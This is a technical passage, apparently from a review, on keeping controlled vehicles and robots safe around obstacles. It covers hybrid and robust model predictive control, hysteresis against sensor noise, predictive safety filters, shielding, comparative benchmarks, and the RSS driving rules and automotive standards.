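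Engineers call this hybrid MPC. Sanfelice notes in *Hybrid Model Predictive Control* that the term covers a wide range of methods, including controllers that store logic states. The planner here does not store δ but chooses it afresh at every decision. This makes δ different from the logic variable in HyRL, and the difference matters when the sensors are noisy.

### Why a plan has to end somewhere safe

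Suppose the car in the running example uses a planner with no terminal set that looks only 1 second ahead, in two half-second steps. The planner keeps the car at 10 m/s unless doing so would make it hit the obstacle within that second. When the car is 13 m away, holding its speed for the whole second would leave 3 m, so it does not brake. Half a second later, it is 8 m away. Under full braking, the car would travel 7.5 m in the next second, so the planner still finds an acceptable plan, even though the car needs 10 m to stop.

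| Time (s) | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Least distance covered in the next second (m) | Does a plan exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 10 | 7.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 7.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 3.625 | 7.5 | 5 | No |

The car now hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s, even though it brakes fully from 8 m away. It could still have stopped comfortably from 13 m away, and every plan it accepted was collision-free.

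A terminal set prevents this. If X_f is the set of states with d ≥ v²/2B, every plan must end with enough room to stop. At 8 m no plan meets this condition, and at 13 m the car can no longer hold its speed but must brake at about 1.9 m/s² or more for the next half second.

This works because X_f is an invariant safe set, and the proof takes the old plan and shifts it:

1. Suppose the plan u_0, …, u_{N−1} satisfies all the constraints and ends in X_f.
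2. The car carries out u_0. If the model is accurate, it reaches the planned state x_1.
3. From there, the remaining actions u_1, …, u_{N−1} still satisfy the constraints and end in X_f.
4. Full braking keeps the car in X_f, so the planner can add it as the last action.

A valid plan therefore also exists at the next decision and at every later one, a property called recursive feasibility. For a stationary obstacle, a long enough horizon has the same effect. A 2-second plan covers the whole stop from 10 m/s, but stopping from 30 m/s with the same brakes takes 6 seconds. *Embedded Hierarchical MPC for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) plans further ahead by dividing planning and tracking between two layers. Its framework provably avoids collisions and is recursively feasible, and it ran on a quadrotor's onboard computer with a horizon five times as long as a single-layer version's.

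### When the smallest disturbance is too much

Step 2 of the proof requires an accurate model and an accurate measurement. For some systems, even small errors can make MPC fail. In *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004) constructed systems that MPC brings to their targets when there are no disturbances, but that may never reach them when there are disturbances, however small.

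The conference version, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), describes two situations in which this can happen. Either the problem restricts the states the system may pass through, as an obstacle does, or it has a terminal constraint and a short horizon. In both, arbitrarily small disturbances can hold the system far from its target while the optimisation problem remains solvable, so recursive feasibility does not prevent the failure. The failure cannot occur in linear systems with convex constraints. It requires a point where both the optimal cost and the chosen action change abruptly.

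MPC can be robust despite such points. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, prove this for a system whose optimal cost jumps along a curve. A single action takes that system from any state into a region that does not touch the curve, so small disturbances cannot keep it at the curve. One action moves a vehicle in front of an obstacle only a short way, so the vehicle is still close to the border between passing left and passing right, where small disturbances can keep it.

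Designers can replace the hard constraint with a cost that grows without limit near the obstacle. *Hybrid MPC* (Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues, 2007) notes that this gives the controller some robustness, but that the margin may be very small at an obstacle. The argument is the discrete-time counterpart of the noise theorem for memoryless policies. Suppose the vehicle moves less than a distance s per decision and is within s of a point from which it would pass the obstacle on the other side. A measurement error smaller than s can make it appear to be at that point. It then takes the action meant for the other side, and wherever this leads, it stays within s of the border between the two choices. Repeated errors of this size can therefore keep it near the border.

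The faster the planner makes decisions, the smaller the error needed to cause this failure. For a car that moves sideways at 1 m/s, an error of just under 10 cm is enough at ten decisions a second, and 1 cm is enough at a hundred. Tuna and colleagues show that faster decisions don't make a vehicle vulnerable to smaller errors when it only has to reach a point on open ground.

### Planning with memory

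Their first remedy, MPC with logic, stores the chosen side q and applies hysteresis to the cost instead of the position. The planner computes the optimal cost V_q for each side and changes sides only if the current side's cost exceeds μ times the better side's cost, where μ > 1.

The test vehicle moved forward at speed 1 and sideways at speed 1 or −1, towards an obstacle 1 unit wide. It started 1.5 units away, near the centre line, and each position reading had a random error of up to 0.8. A larger μ widens the gap between the line where the vehicle switches to the left and the line where it switches to the right. Each row of the table covers 50,000 runs per decision interval, and the first row shows ordinary MPC.

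| Gap between the lines | Crashes, 0.1 s interval | Switches per run | Crashes, 0.001 s interval | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,110 | 2.61 | 6,125 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 1,575 | 1.13 | 2,638 | 101 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 0.46 | 298 | 17.7 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.54 |

Ordinary MPC crashed in 10 to 12 per cent of runs, and more frequently when it recomputed its control more often. For this vehicle, Tuna and colleagues also guarantee that noise causes no crash if it is at most half the gap and the vehicle starts more than 0.5 plus half the gap before the obstacle. These conditions match the earlier calculation for HyRL, in which the overlap had to be twice the largest error. For errors of 0.8, the gap must be 1.6, which here requires μ ≈ 5. The vehicle then keeps to its side until the objective value for the other side is about one fifth as large.

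The second remedy, MPC with memory, stores the next few actions of the last plan and follows them unless a completely new plan would reduce the objective function by a factor of μ. In one simulation, an obstacle kept moving into the vehicle's path with a delay of one step. Under ordinary MPC, the vehicle changed direction each time and never got past. With five stored actions and μ = 1.4, it kept to the right and reached its target.

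Without noise, both versions provably reach the target if the horizon is long enough. Only an informal argument supports their robustness in general, and the bound that guarantees no crashes applies only to the simple vehicle above. If μ is too large, the vehicle may also stay on its current side even after a lorry has blocked that side.

### Tubes and tightened constraints

Memory protects the choice of side, but a gust of wind or a slope can still push the vehicle off its planned path. In tube MPC, the planner works with an undisturbed model whose state is x̄, and a simple feedback rule steers the real vehicle towards it:

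u = ū + K(x − x̄).

If the disturbances are bounded and the feedback gain K is suitable, the difference x − x̄ between the actual and planned states stays in a fixed set Z. The vehicle therefore stays inside a tube around the plan. The planner tightens its constraints by the width of the tube and reserves some of the steering and braking for the feedback.

Suppose the running example's car needs up to 1 m/s² of its braking for corrections, and that these keep it within 0.3 m of the plan. The plan may then brake at no more than 4 m/s² and has to stop 0.3 m short of the obstacle. At 10 m/s, the car must start braking 12.5 + 0.3 = 12.8 m from the obstacle instead of 10 m, so robustness adds 2.8 m.

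The set Z is harder to find for vehicles with nonlinear dynamics. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) has to assume that the disturbances and the operating range are small enough for the error to behave almost linearly. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) guarantees that the constraints hold for every disturbance up to a given size, but it requires the permitted states to form a convex polytope. The free space around an obstacle is not convex, so the side on which the vehicle will pass has to be chosen first.

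A tube can also protect that choice from sensor noise, but only if each new plan starts from x̄ instead of from the measured position. The stored x̄ then acts as a memory, and noise cannot change the choice because it never reaches the planner.

### Planning as a check on a learner

A planner that can find a safe way to stop can also judge a learned policy. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call this a predictive safety filter. It solves the MPC problem with a different objective, which is to keep the first action as close as possible to the learner's proposal u_L:

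minimise ‖u_L − u_0‖, subject to the model, the constraints and x_N ∈ X_f.

If the running example's car is 13 m from the obstacle and the learner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the filter brakes at 1.9 m/s² instead. If the filter finds no plan at a later step, it follows the rest of the last valid one. That plan ends in the terminal set, where a controller already known to be safe takes over.

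With an exact model, the filter keeps the vehicle within its constraints forever. Wabersich and Zeilinger also let the filter use a model learned from data. They tighten the constraints along the plan to account for the model's uncertainty, and the filter then guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the vehicle satisfies all constraints at all times. They demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum. As in the disturbance-feedback method, the permitted states form a convex polytope, so when the vehicle could pass an obstacle on either side, the method needs an additional choice of side.

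The later paper *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) notes that minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. It adds a second optimization problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and brings the system back to states where the original filter works. This suits a car that has slid slightly outside its safe set on ice but has not hit anything.

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, uses simulation instead of optimisation. Before the learner acts, a program simulates its proposed action for one step and then simulates a backup policy, which for a car may be to brake. If the backup policy brings the vehicle to a safe rest within N steps, the program allows the learner's action; otherwise, it uses the backup policy.

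Here, too short a horizon makes the car slower than necessary but keeps it safe, the opposite of its effect in plain MPC. After accelerating to 11 m/s, the running example's car needs five half-second steps to stop. If the program simulates fewer steps, the simulation ends before the car stops, so the program rejects the action, however far away the obstacle is. The effect is the same if the program runs out of time.

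Bastani proves that the vehicle stays safe forever, provided it starts in a safe resting state, its motion is deterministic and known, and it perceives the obstacles accurately. The backup policy can be learned, because the program tests it before relying on it. But the program tests only one backup policy, whereas a predictive safety filter could also find a way to swerve around an obstacle if its solver succeeds.

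### The action governor

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints*, do most of the planning in advance. Their method applies to piecewise-affine systems, which follow a different linear rule in each region of the state space:

x⁺ = A_q x + B_q u + f_q + E_q w, when x is in region q.

The road with the wet patch fits this form, with one region for dry ground and one for wet. The matrices may be uncertain within known limits, and w is a bounded disturbance.

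The program finds the safe states by repeatedly removing unsafe ones, as in shield synthesis, but without a grid. The remaining states form a union of polyhedra, which may have a hole where there is an obstacle. While the vehicle runs, the governor searches for the action closest to the learner's that leads into one of these polyhedra, whatever the disturbance. Integer variables select the polyhedron, so the search is again a mixed-integer quadratic program, but it covers one step instead of a whole horizon.

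Li and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, the governor always finds an action and the system never violates its constraints, even while the learner is still exploring. The proof holds in the limit of infinitely many rounds of removal, but in practice the program stops after a finite number k. The remaining set then guarantees safety for only k steps, unless further rounds would remove nothing more. In the running example, a car moving at 10 m/s and 8 m from the obstacle would still count as safe after two half-second rounds, but not after four.

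The governor was tested on a mass attached to a spring, not on a vehicle. A network was also trained to imitate the corrected actions. Using it removes the need to solve the problem online, but it may violate the constraints.

Learning can also adjust a planner without overriding its output. In *Reinforcement-Adaptive Visibility-Graph Planning for Robust Humanoid Navigation* (Singal, 2026), a learned policy sets how much to enlarge each obstacle on a walking robot's map. A conventional planner then finds the shortest path, and MPC follows it. Because training included delays and noisy observations, the policy could learn where the robot needs more room. Under delay, the robot intruded much less deeply into the obstacle zones than it did with fixed margins. The constraints still come from the MPC layer, so any guarantee depends on that layer's model, and changing the margins does not make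 the model more accurate.

### Does the model have to be simple?

Recent results only partly support the argument, often made by advocates of learned controllers, that MPC has to simplify its model of the vehicle to run in real time. The planner of Hajieghrary and colleagues uses a simple bicycle model that ignores tyre slip. Over 28,131 problems from 150 recorded traffic scenes, it took a median of 28 milliseconds, but the slowest 1 per cent of problems took at least 1.08 seconds, and the slowest of all took 5.74 seconds, in which time a car at 10 m/s travels 57 m.

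Hajieghrary and colleagues gave their planner's solver a limit of 90 milliseconds, but the longest solve took 104 milliseconds, and the solver stopped before finishing in 11.9 per cent of cases. Some of the unfinished plans were physically impossible. In one, the first step put the car 15.5 m from where the model would have put it. They therefore keep only the planned controls and recompute the motion from the model. The recomputed motion is physically possible but may still lead to a collision, and they describe the planner as a prototype without formal safety guarantees.

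In these cases the main source of delay is the obstacle constraints, rather than a more detailed vehicle model. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026) reports that adding obstacles sharply increased a nonlinear planner's computing time and often left it without a solution, even though the vehicle model stayed the same. A linearised version ran in real time, so simplifying the model did help. *Mixed-Integer MPC-Based Motion Planning Using Hybrid Zonotopes With Tight Relaxations* likewise identifies non-convex constraints as a major barrier to running MPC in real time on a vehicle's own computer.

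A solution found quickly can also be poor. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) uses a realistic tyre model to simulate a race among obstacles. It compares conventional MPC with a method that samples random action sequences and with a combination of the two guided by reachability analysis. The success and collision rates come from the main simulation, and the times from a separate real-time run on a desktop processor.

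| Planner | Successful runs | Collisions | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional MPC | 42% | 58% | 1.06 ms |
| Random sampling | 0% | 38% | 8.58 ms |
| Combination | 98% | 0% | 20.37 ms |

Conventional MPC was by far the fastest and finished well within the time available, so computing time does not explain its collisions. It improved its plan only three times per decision, and may have settled on poor plans near the obstacles. The combination ran 40 times a second, which allows 25 milliseconds per decision, but its slowest decision took 28.

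Ordinary driving speeds are less demanding. In *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025), MPC took 28 milliseconds on average to plan how a car at 6 m/s would overtake an obstacle moving at 4 m/s, and it succeeded. In the paper's other scenario, it took 14 milliseconds but failed.

Simplification is most useful on the modest computers that many vehicles carry. In *Dodging the Moose*, Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026) drove an electric car at 5 to 7 m/s towards an obstacle that appeared suddenly. The planner ran five times a second on a 2 GHz processor and modelled the car as a point whose acceleration it could set. Even with this simple model, it had time for only ten rounds of optimization. At 6 m/s it steered far more sharply than necessary. In the hardest case, with the car at 7 m/s and 1.4 seconds from the obstacle, it found no feasible plan.

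Planners usually save time by starting from the previous plan, but a plan made for an empty road is a poor first guess when an obstacle appears. Gharavi and colleagues blended the planner's output with a precomputed manoeuvre that steers as hard as the car can. The car then avoided the obstacle even in the hardest case tested. The test is mainly evidence about steering, because a car with the running example's brakes could have avoided the collision by braking alone. It would have stopped from 7 m/s in 4.9 m, half the available distance.

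A simple model saves time, but choosing which side of the obstacle to pass is still difficult, and the model introduces errors at the limits of grip. A faster computer shortens the typical solve, but a hard guarantee needs a bound on the longest solve time. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such bound and measured their times on a workstation. A late plan is much less dangerous if the previous one ended in a terminal set, because the car can then carry out the rest of the old plan and stop.

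## What have side-by-side tests and trials on vehicles shown?

The success rates in the previous sections come from different vehicles, speeds and obstacles, so they do not show which method is better. A few studies have run several methods on the same task. In many of them, the vehicles with a working safety check never collided, and the methods differed mainly in how often they overruled the controller and whether the vehicle reached its destination. Trials on physical vehicles are rarer, and many are run at walking pace.

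### Replace, project or mask

In 2023, Krasowski and colleagues published a benchmark of provably safe reinforcement learning, sorting the methods by how each handles an unsafe action. Suppose the car in the running example is travelling at 10 m/s, 12 m from the obstacle, and the learner's chosen action is to accelerate. The wider dL envelope permits any deceleration from about 2.8 to 5 m/s².

- Replacement, as in VSRL, substitutes some safe action, such as braking at 5 m/s².
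- Projection, as in the quadratic program for barrier functions, makes the smallest safe change, so the car brakes at 2.8 m/s².
- Masking, as in Justified Speculative Control, lets the learner itself pick a value between 2.8 and 5 m/s².

The benchmark tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. On the pendulum, only the provably safe methods guaranteed safety. Although comparatively simple, replacement performed best overall, possibly because projection leaves the system at the edge of its safe set, where the next action will probably need correcting too. Penalising the learner for each correction also improved training. In Wang's motorway tests, a similar penalty increased arrivals when the traffic reacted to the vehicle but reduced them in recorded traffic, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

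Neither task contains an obstacle, so neither requires a choice between left and right. The ranking may not hold for a vehicle that has to get past an obstacle.

An older benchmark does include obstacles. Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, simulated robots that had to reach a series of goals while a person moved around them. The robots ranged from a ball and a unicycle, which can move only along its heading, to two kinds of arm. Each method used an energy function that rises as the robot gets into danger:

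- The potential-field and sliding-mode methods add a push away from danger once the energy crosses a threshold.
- The safe set algorithm waits for the same threshold, then makes the smallest correction that brings the energy down fast enough.
- The barrier method limits how fast the energy may rise even before the threshold.

The safe set algorithm and the barrier method did best. The safe set algorithm intervened less often but more sharply. Wei and Liu combined the two by applying the barrier method's limit only beyond the threshold, and the combination did best in most of the tests. But they designed it after seeing results from the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage. Their framework also leaves out limits on the control input, such as a car's maximum braking.

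### Three filters with the same backup

The clearest recent comparison is *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which tested three filters. Each relies on a backup manoeuvre, such as pulling into an empty lane, that ends in a state where the vehicle can remain safe.

- A backup barrier function makes the smallest change to the controller's action that keeps the backup available.
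- Model predictive shielding, the method that Bastani proposed, lets the controller act for one more step if the backup would still work afterwards.
- Gatekeeper considers many later moments for switching to the backup, and lets the controller continue if any of them would work.

Gatekeeper permits the controller's action in every state where model predictive shielding does, because it tests several switching times, including the only one that shielding tests. The two rules agree for a car accelerating towards a stationary obstacle, because if the car can no longer stop in time after accelerating for half a second, it cannot do so after accelerating for longer. They can differ when the obstacle moves, since an escape route that is blocked now may be open later.

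In the first task, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to travel down a hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passed through at 3 m/s, and the only shelter was a pocket in the side wall. In the second task, a car had to drive at 10 m/s on a straight five-lane road. The car's model had eight state variables and realistic tyre forces. The table gives averages over five trials with random starting conditions.

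| Task | Filter | Time under the original controller | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Road | Backup barrier function | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 ms |
| Road | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
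| Road | Gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms |

In the hallway, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot sheltered during the obstacle's first pass and then set off for the goal. When Kim and colleagues tested the switching times in parallel, gatekeeper's computing time in the hallway fell to 1.30 ms.

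On the road, the car's own lane was clear, so it could have driven safely without the filters. The first two filters still made it change lanes, because their safety check was based on the backup manoeuvre rather than the lane the car was in. This task therefore measures unnecessary interventions and provides little evidence of how well the filters prevent accidents.

The comparison is fair in that all three filters used the same model and the same backup. But five trials is a small sample, one of the researchers had helped to develop gatekeeper, and both tasks favour a filter that looks far ahead. On the road, gatekeeper checked up to six seconds of normal driving followed by three seconds of backup. It therefore requires the positions of other vehicles up to nine seconds ahead, which are much easier to obtain in a simulation than in traffic. The filters were also tested with conventional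 controllers rather than learned policies.

The computing times differ partly because each type of filter does different work while the vehicle moves. An ordinary barrier filter has only a one-step constraint, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes, but the backup barrier function also has to simulate the backup and constrain many points along it. All the road times in the table still fit within the 50 ms between checks.

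Wang and Althoff's safety layer was too slow. It took 473 ms on average on a server, but the car was supposed to replan every 400 ms. Predicting what other road users might do took 185 ms of that time. Wang and Althoff expect the layer to run faster once they remove the Python parts of their software.

*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compares two filters on a physical robot arm rather than a vehicle. Both filters correct the same learned policy, one using a reachability value and the other using the distance to the obstacle. The arm never collided under either filter. The reachability filter began to correct the arm 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before its closest approach, and the distance filter only about 0.1 seconds before. The earlier corrections made the motion smoother. Part of the difference in timing may come from tuning, since a barrier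 function that limits the approach speed more strictly also intervenes earlier.

### Learned controllers against their rivals

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints*, built the barrier into the policy instead of adding a filter. Their controller computes the action as

u = v + ρ∇B(v) + K∇B(x),

where B is a barrier that rises steeply near the limits of the controls or the edge of an obstacle. Its slope ∇B acts like a force that pushes the vehicle away. The learner chooses the basic action v and the strengths ρ and K. A second mechanism, multi-step evaluation, predicts the next few steps and accepts a change to the policy only if they look safe.

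This controller was compared with constrained reinforcement learning in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. In one test the obstacles were in random places, and in the other they were between the vehicle and its target.

| Method | Collided, random obstacles | Arrived | Collided, obstacles in the way | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 10% | 90% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
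| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 9.5% | 90.5% | 80% | 20% |
| Barrier policy alone | 2.5% | 97.5% | 23% | 77% |
| Barrier policy with multi-step evaluation | 0% | 94.5% | 0% | 59.5% |

The last row shows that, with obstacles in the way, the full method never collided, but the vehicle did not arrive in 40.5 per cent of runs. Without multi-step evaluation, it arrived more often but crashed in almost a quarter of runs.

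The comparison favours the barrier policy, which learned from a model of the vehicle and needed only 5,000 samples, while its rivals had no model and used 330,000. The rivals' training figures are the same for both tests, so they probably never trained on the harder layout. The results still fit the earlier argument that a policy can meet a limit on average cost and yet be dangerous in a particular place. The rivals collided in a tenth of runs with random obstacles, but in four-fifths when an obstacle was always in the way.

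Planners can also benefit from learning. *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (2025) adds a neural barrier function to MPC that works by sampling random action sequences. The test vehicle was AutoRally, a scaled-down off-road car, which had to drive round a track with obstacles at a target speed of 12 m/s. A laptop processor computed only 30 sample trajectories per round of optimisation. With the neural barrier, the collision rate was 6 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for S-MPPI and 100 per cent for two plain sampling methods. The method with the barrier was the slowest of the four at 74 decisions a second, but at the target speed the car moves only 16 cm between decisions. Thirty samples are very few for a plain sampling method, and the gap would probably narrow with more, so the test mainly shows that a small computer is enough when the planner has the barrier.

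A baseline sometimes does worse for reasons unrelated to its control method. *Point Cloud-Based Control Barrier Functions for Model Predictive Control in Safety-Critical Navigation* (2025) compares its planner with two others on a simulated Jackal, a small wheeled robot, limited to 1.2 m/s. One of these was also an MPC planner with a barrier function, but it enclosed every obstacle in an ellipse, which made it too cautious around hollow obstacles. It also failed to group the sensor readings from irregular objects into obstacles, so the robot hit tables. Poor perception caused these collisions, and they would have occurred under any control law that received the same ellipses.

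### Small robots and full-size cars

Zhang and colleagues also tested their policy outdoors. A two-wheel-drive robot had to follow a path and overtake another vehicle moving along it at 0.3 m/s. They compared the policy with three MPC planners, which represented the other vehicle by a circle, an ellipse or a barrier function. Each planner planned 20 steps ahead and had to produce an action every 100 ms.

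No method caused a collision. The learned policy overtook in all three path settings. When the points that defined the path were 7 cm apart, the planners stayed behind the other vehicle in every setting tried. With points 56 or 112 cm apart, they also overtook but strayed further from the path. Their mean squared error during the manoeuvre was 0.43 to 1.62, compared with 0.24 to 0.37 for the policy. In another test, a person steered the other vehicle into the robot's way by remote control, and the robot avoided it.

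Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to computing time. In C++, the policy took 0.04 ms, while the planners averaged 140, 135 and 94 ms. Two of the three planners therefore missed the deadline on average, and the third often missed it too. The researchers tuned the planners' safety terms, trying at least eleven settings for the barrier version, but they kept a long horizon and a general-purpose solver that could not meet the deadline. The city planner of Hajieghrary and colleagues usually met the same deadline, though on a workstation, so a better match of solver and computer might have removed much of the difference. The results table also lists only one outcome per setting.

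Their second vehicle was a full-size electric HongQi EHS3. The policy steered, while a separate controller set the speed. The car learned as it drove, passed the obstacles on its path without a collision and returned to the path. The trial tested no other method, and the car received the obstacles' positions in advance. When it came near an obstacle, the software changed the permitted range of sideways positions. If that range was a single interval, it already determined on which side the car would pass, so the learner never had to choose a side, which is the choice that causes trouble in front of an obstacle.

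Another kind of hardware trial tests whether a proof about a model can be carried through to machine code. VeriPhy, a toolchain that Brandon Bohrer and colleagues presented in 2018, turns a proved dL model into a program with monitors and extends the proof to the executable. The guarantee then also covers rounding and compiler errors, which a proof about real numbers leaves out. They ran the resulting code on inexpensive ground robots. This is good evidence that the guarantee can extend to code running on a real processor, but a trial on a small robot does not test the model of a car's brakes and tyres.

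Braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the running example's brakes, a robot at 1.2 m/s stops in 14 cm and a car at 30 m/s in 90 m. A half-metre error in the measured distance would be disastrous for the robot and minor for the car, but the car has to detect the obstacle 625 times as far away. The full-size trials described earlier, by Jiang and colleagues at about 15 m/s and by Gharavi and colleagues at 5 to 7 m/s, come closer to city speeds, but the car did not have to deal with other drivers in either trial.

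Competitions provide a rough check on which methods engineers trust. In the annual BARN Challenge, teams program a Jackal to cross cramped obstacle courses as fast as possible without collisions. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024) concluded from that year's results that the field had adopted new machine-learning approaches. But every team in the 2025 and 2026 physical finals used classical navigation without machine learning. Only nine teams entered the simulation round in 2025 and four attended the finals, according to the competition's website, *ICRA 2026 BARN Challenge*. The teams also differ in skill and preparation, so the results do not isolate the effect of the method, but they provide no evidence that learned controllers have displaced classical ones in tight spaces.

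### A distance rule for the road

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. Its best-known rule sets the smallest safe distance behind another vehicle:

d_min = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2b_f, or zero if this is negative.

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and ρ is its response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response time, and then it brakes at b or more. The front car travels at v_f and brakes at b_f or less.

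For the running example's car and a stationary obstacle, with ρ = 0.5 s, the formula gives 17.35 m. This equals the threshold from the dL proof, because both calculations assume that the car accelerates for one interval and then brakes. Other RSS rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places with a blocked view. If a distance becomes unsafe, the car must respond in a prescribed way, usually by braking. The aim is legal safety, as in Wang and Althoff's method.

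The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s and the one in front can brake at 8 m/s². If the car behind is assumed to brake at only 5 m/s², it must stay 55 m back. If it is assumed to brake at 8 m/s², 19 m is enough. Assuming weaker braking to allow for a wet road or worn tyres therefore almost triples the gap, and other drivers may cut into it.

RSS can also serve as a shield for a learner, but the safe response depends on where the car is. In their review of earlier work, Wang and Althoff say that an RSS-based shield for intersections does not guarantee safety, because it assumes that braking is always safe. A car that stops in the middle of an intersection may be in the path of crossing traffic.

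Little is public about which formal checks, if any, can override the planning software in driverless fleets, so a fleet's low crash rate is not evidence for any particular method. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues found that developers widely used simulated scenarios to supplement road tests, and that formal methods were less common.

### What standards ask for

The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from component failures, such as a broken brake sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed, such as a policy that steers into an obstacle because two routes look equally good. Its goal is for developers to minimise known and unknown unsafe scenarios, but it sets no pass mark. Zhao and colleagues describe some of the regulations in force in 2022 as relatively weak because they required checks only of "a number of scenarios that are critical".

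Since 2021, German law has required cars with automated driving functions to have an accident-prevention system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If harm to one interest or another is unavoidable, the system must put the protection of human life first and may not weigh people by personal characteristics. To apply this rule, the system has to recognise when harm is unavoidable, which invariant safe sets could help it do. In the running example, a car travelling at 10 m/s can avoid a collision from 10.5 m away but not from 9.5 m. A system that judges a collision unavoidable too early might prepare for an impact when it should still brake or swerve, and one that does so too late loses time to prepare. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a formal calculation could also help to settle liability. The result would be only as reliable as the assumed braking figure, which the two sides in a lawsuit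 might well dispute.

They also note that it was unclear in 2022 how much of a manufacturer's own testing would count towards official approval, and whether each software update would require repeating the tests. These questions matter for learned controllers because a new round of training changes the whole network, so test results for the old one may no longer apply. A proof about a control envelope still holds after retraining, as long as the monitor stays in place. This is an advantage over testing alone, and Zhao and colleagues rate formal methods highest for savings on repeated verification. They still consider a combination of proofs, simulated scenarios and road tests necessary in many cases, since only road tests show whether the model fits the car.

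### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have tested hysteresis switching, a shield, a barrier function and MPC all on the same task. De Priester and colleagues compared their hybrid controllers with unprotected learned policies, and Tuna and colleagues compared MPC with memory to MPC without it. Kim and colleagues included no method that remembers which side to pass on. Nobody seems to have compared a monitor from a dL proof with a shield computed on a grid, using the same learner and the same vehicle.

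The existing benchmarks would probably miss the problem that hysteresis solves, because it affects few starting positions. For the DQN car, at most about 7 per cent were at risk. Five random trials would include none of these positions about 70 per cent of the time, and even a trial that started from one might succeed if the sensor errors were random instead of alternating. A useful test would start the vehicle directly in front of the obstacle, apply the worst sequence of errors to every method, and count stalls as well as collisions.
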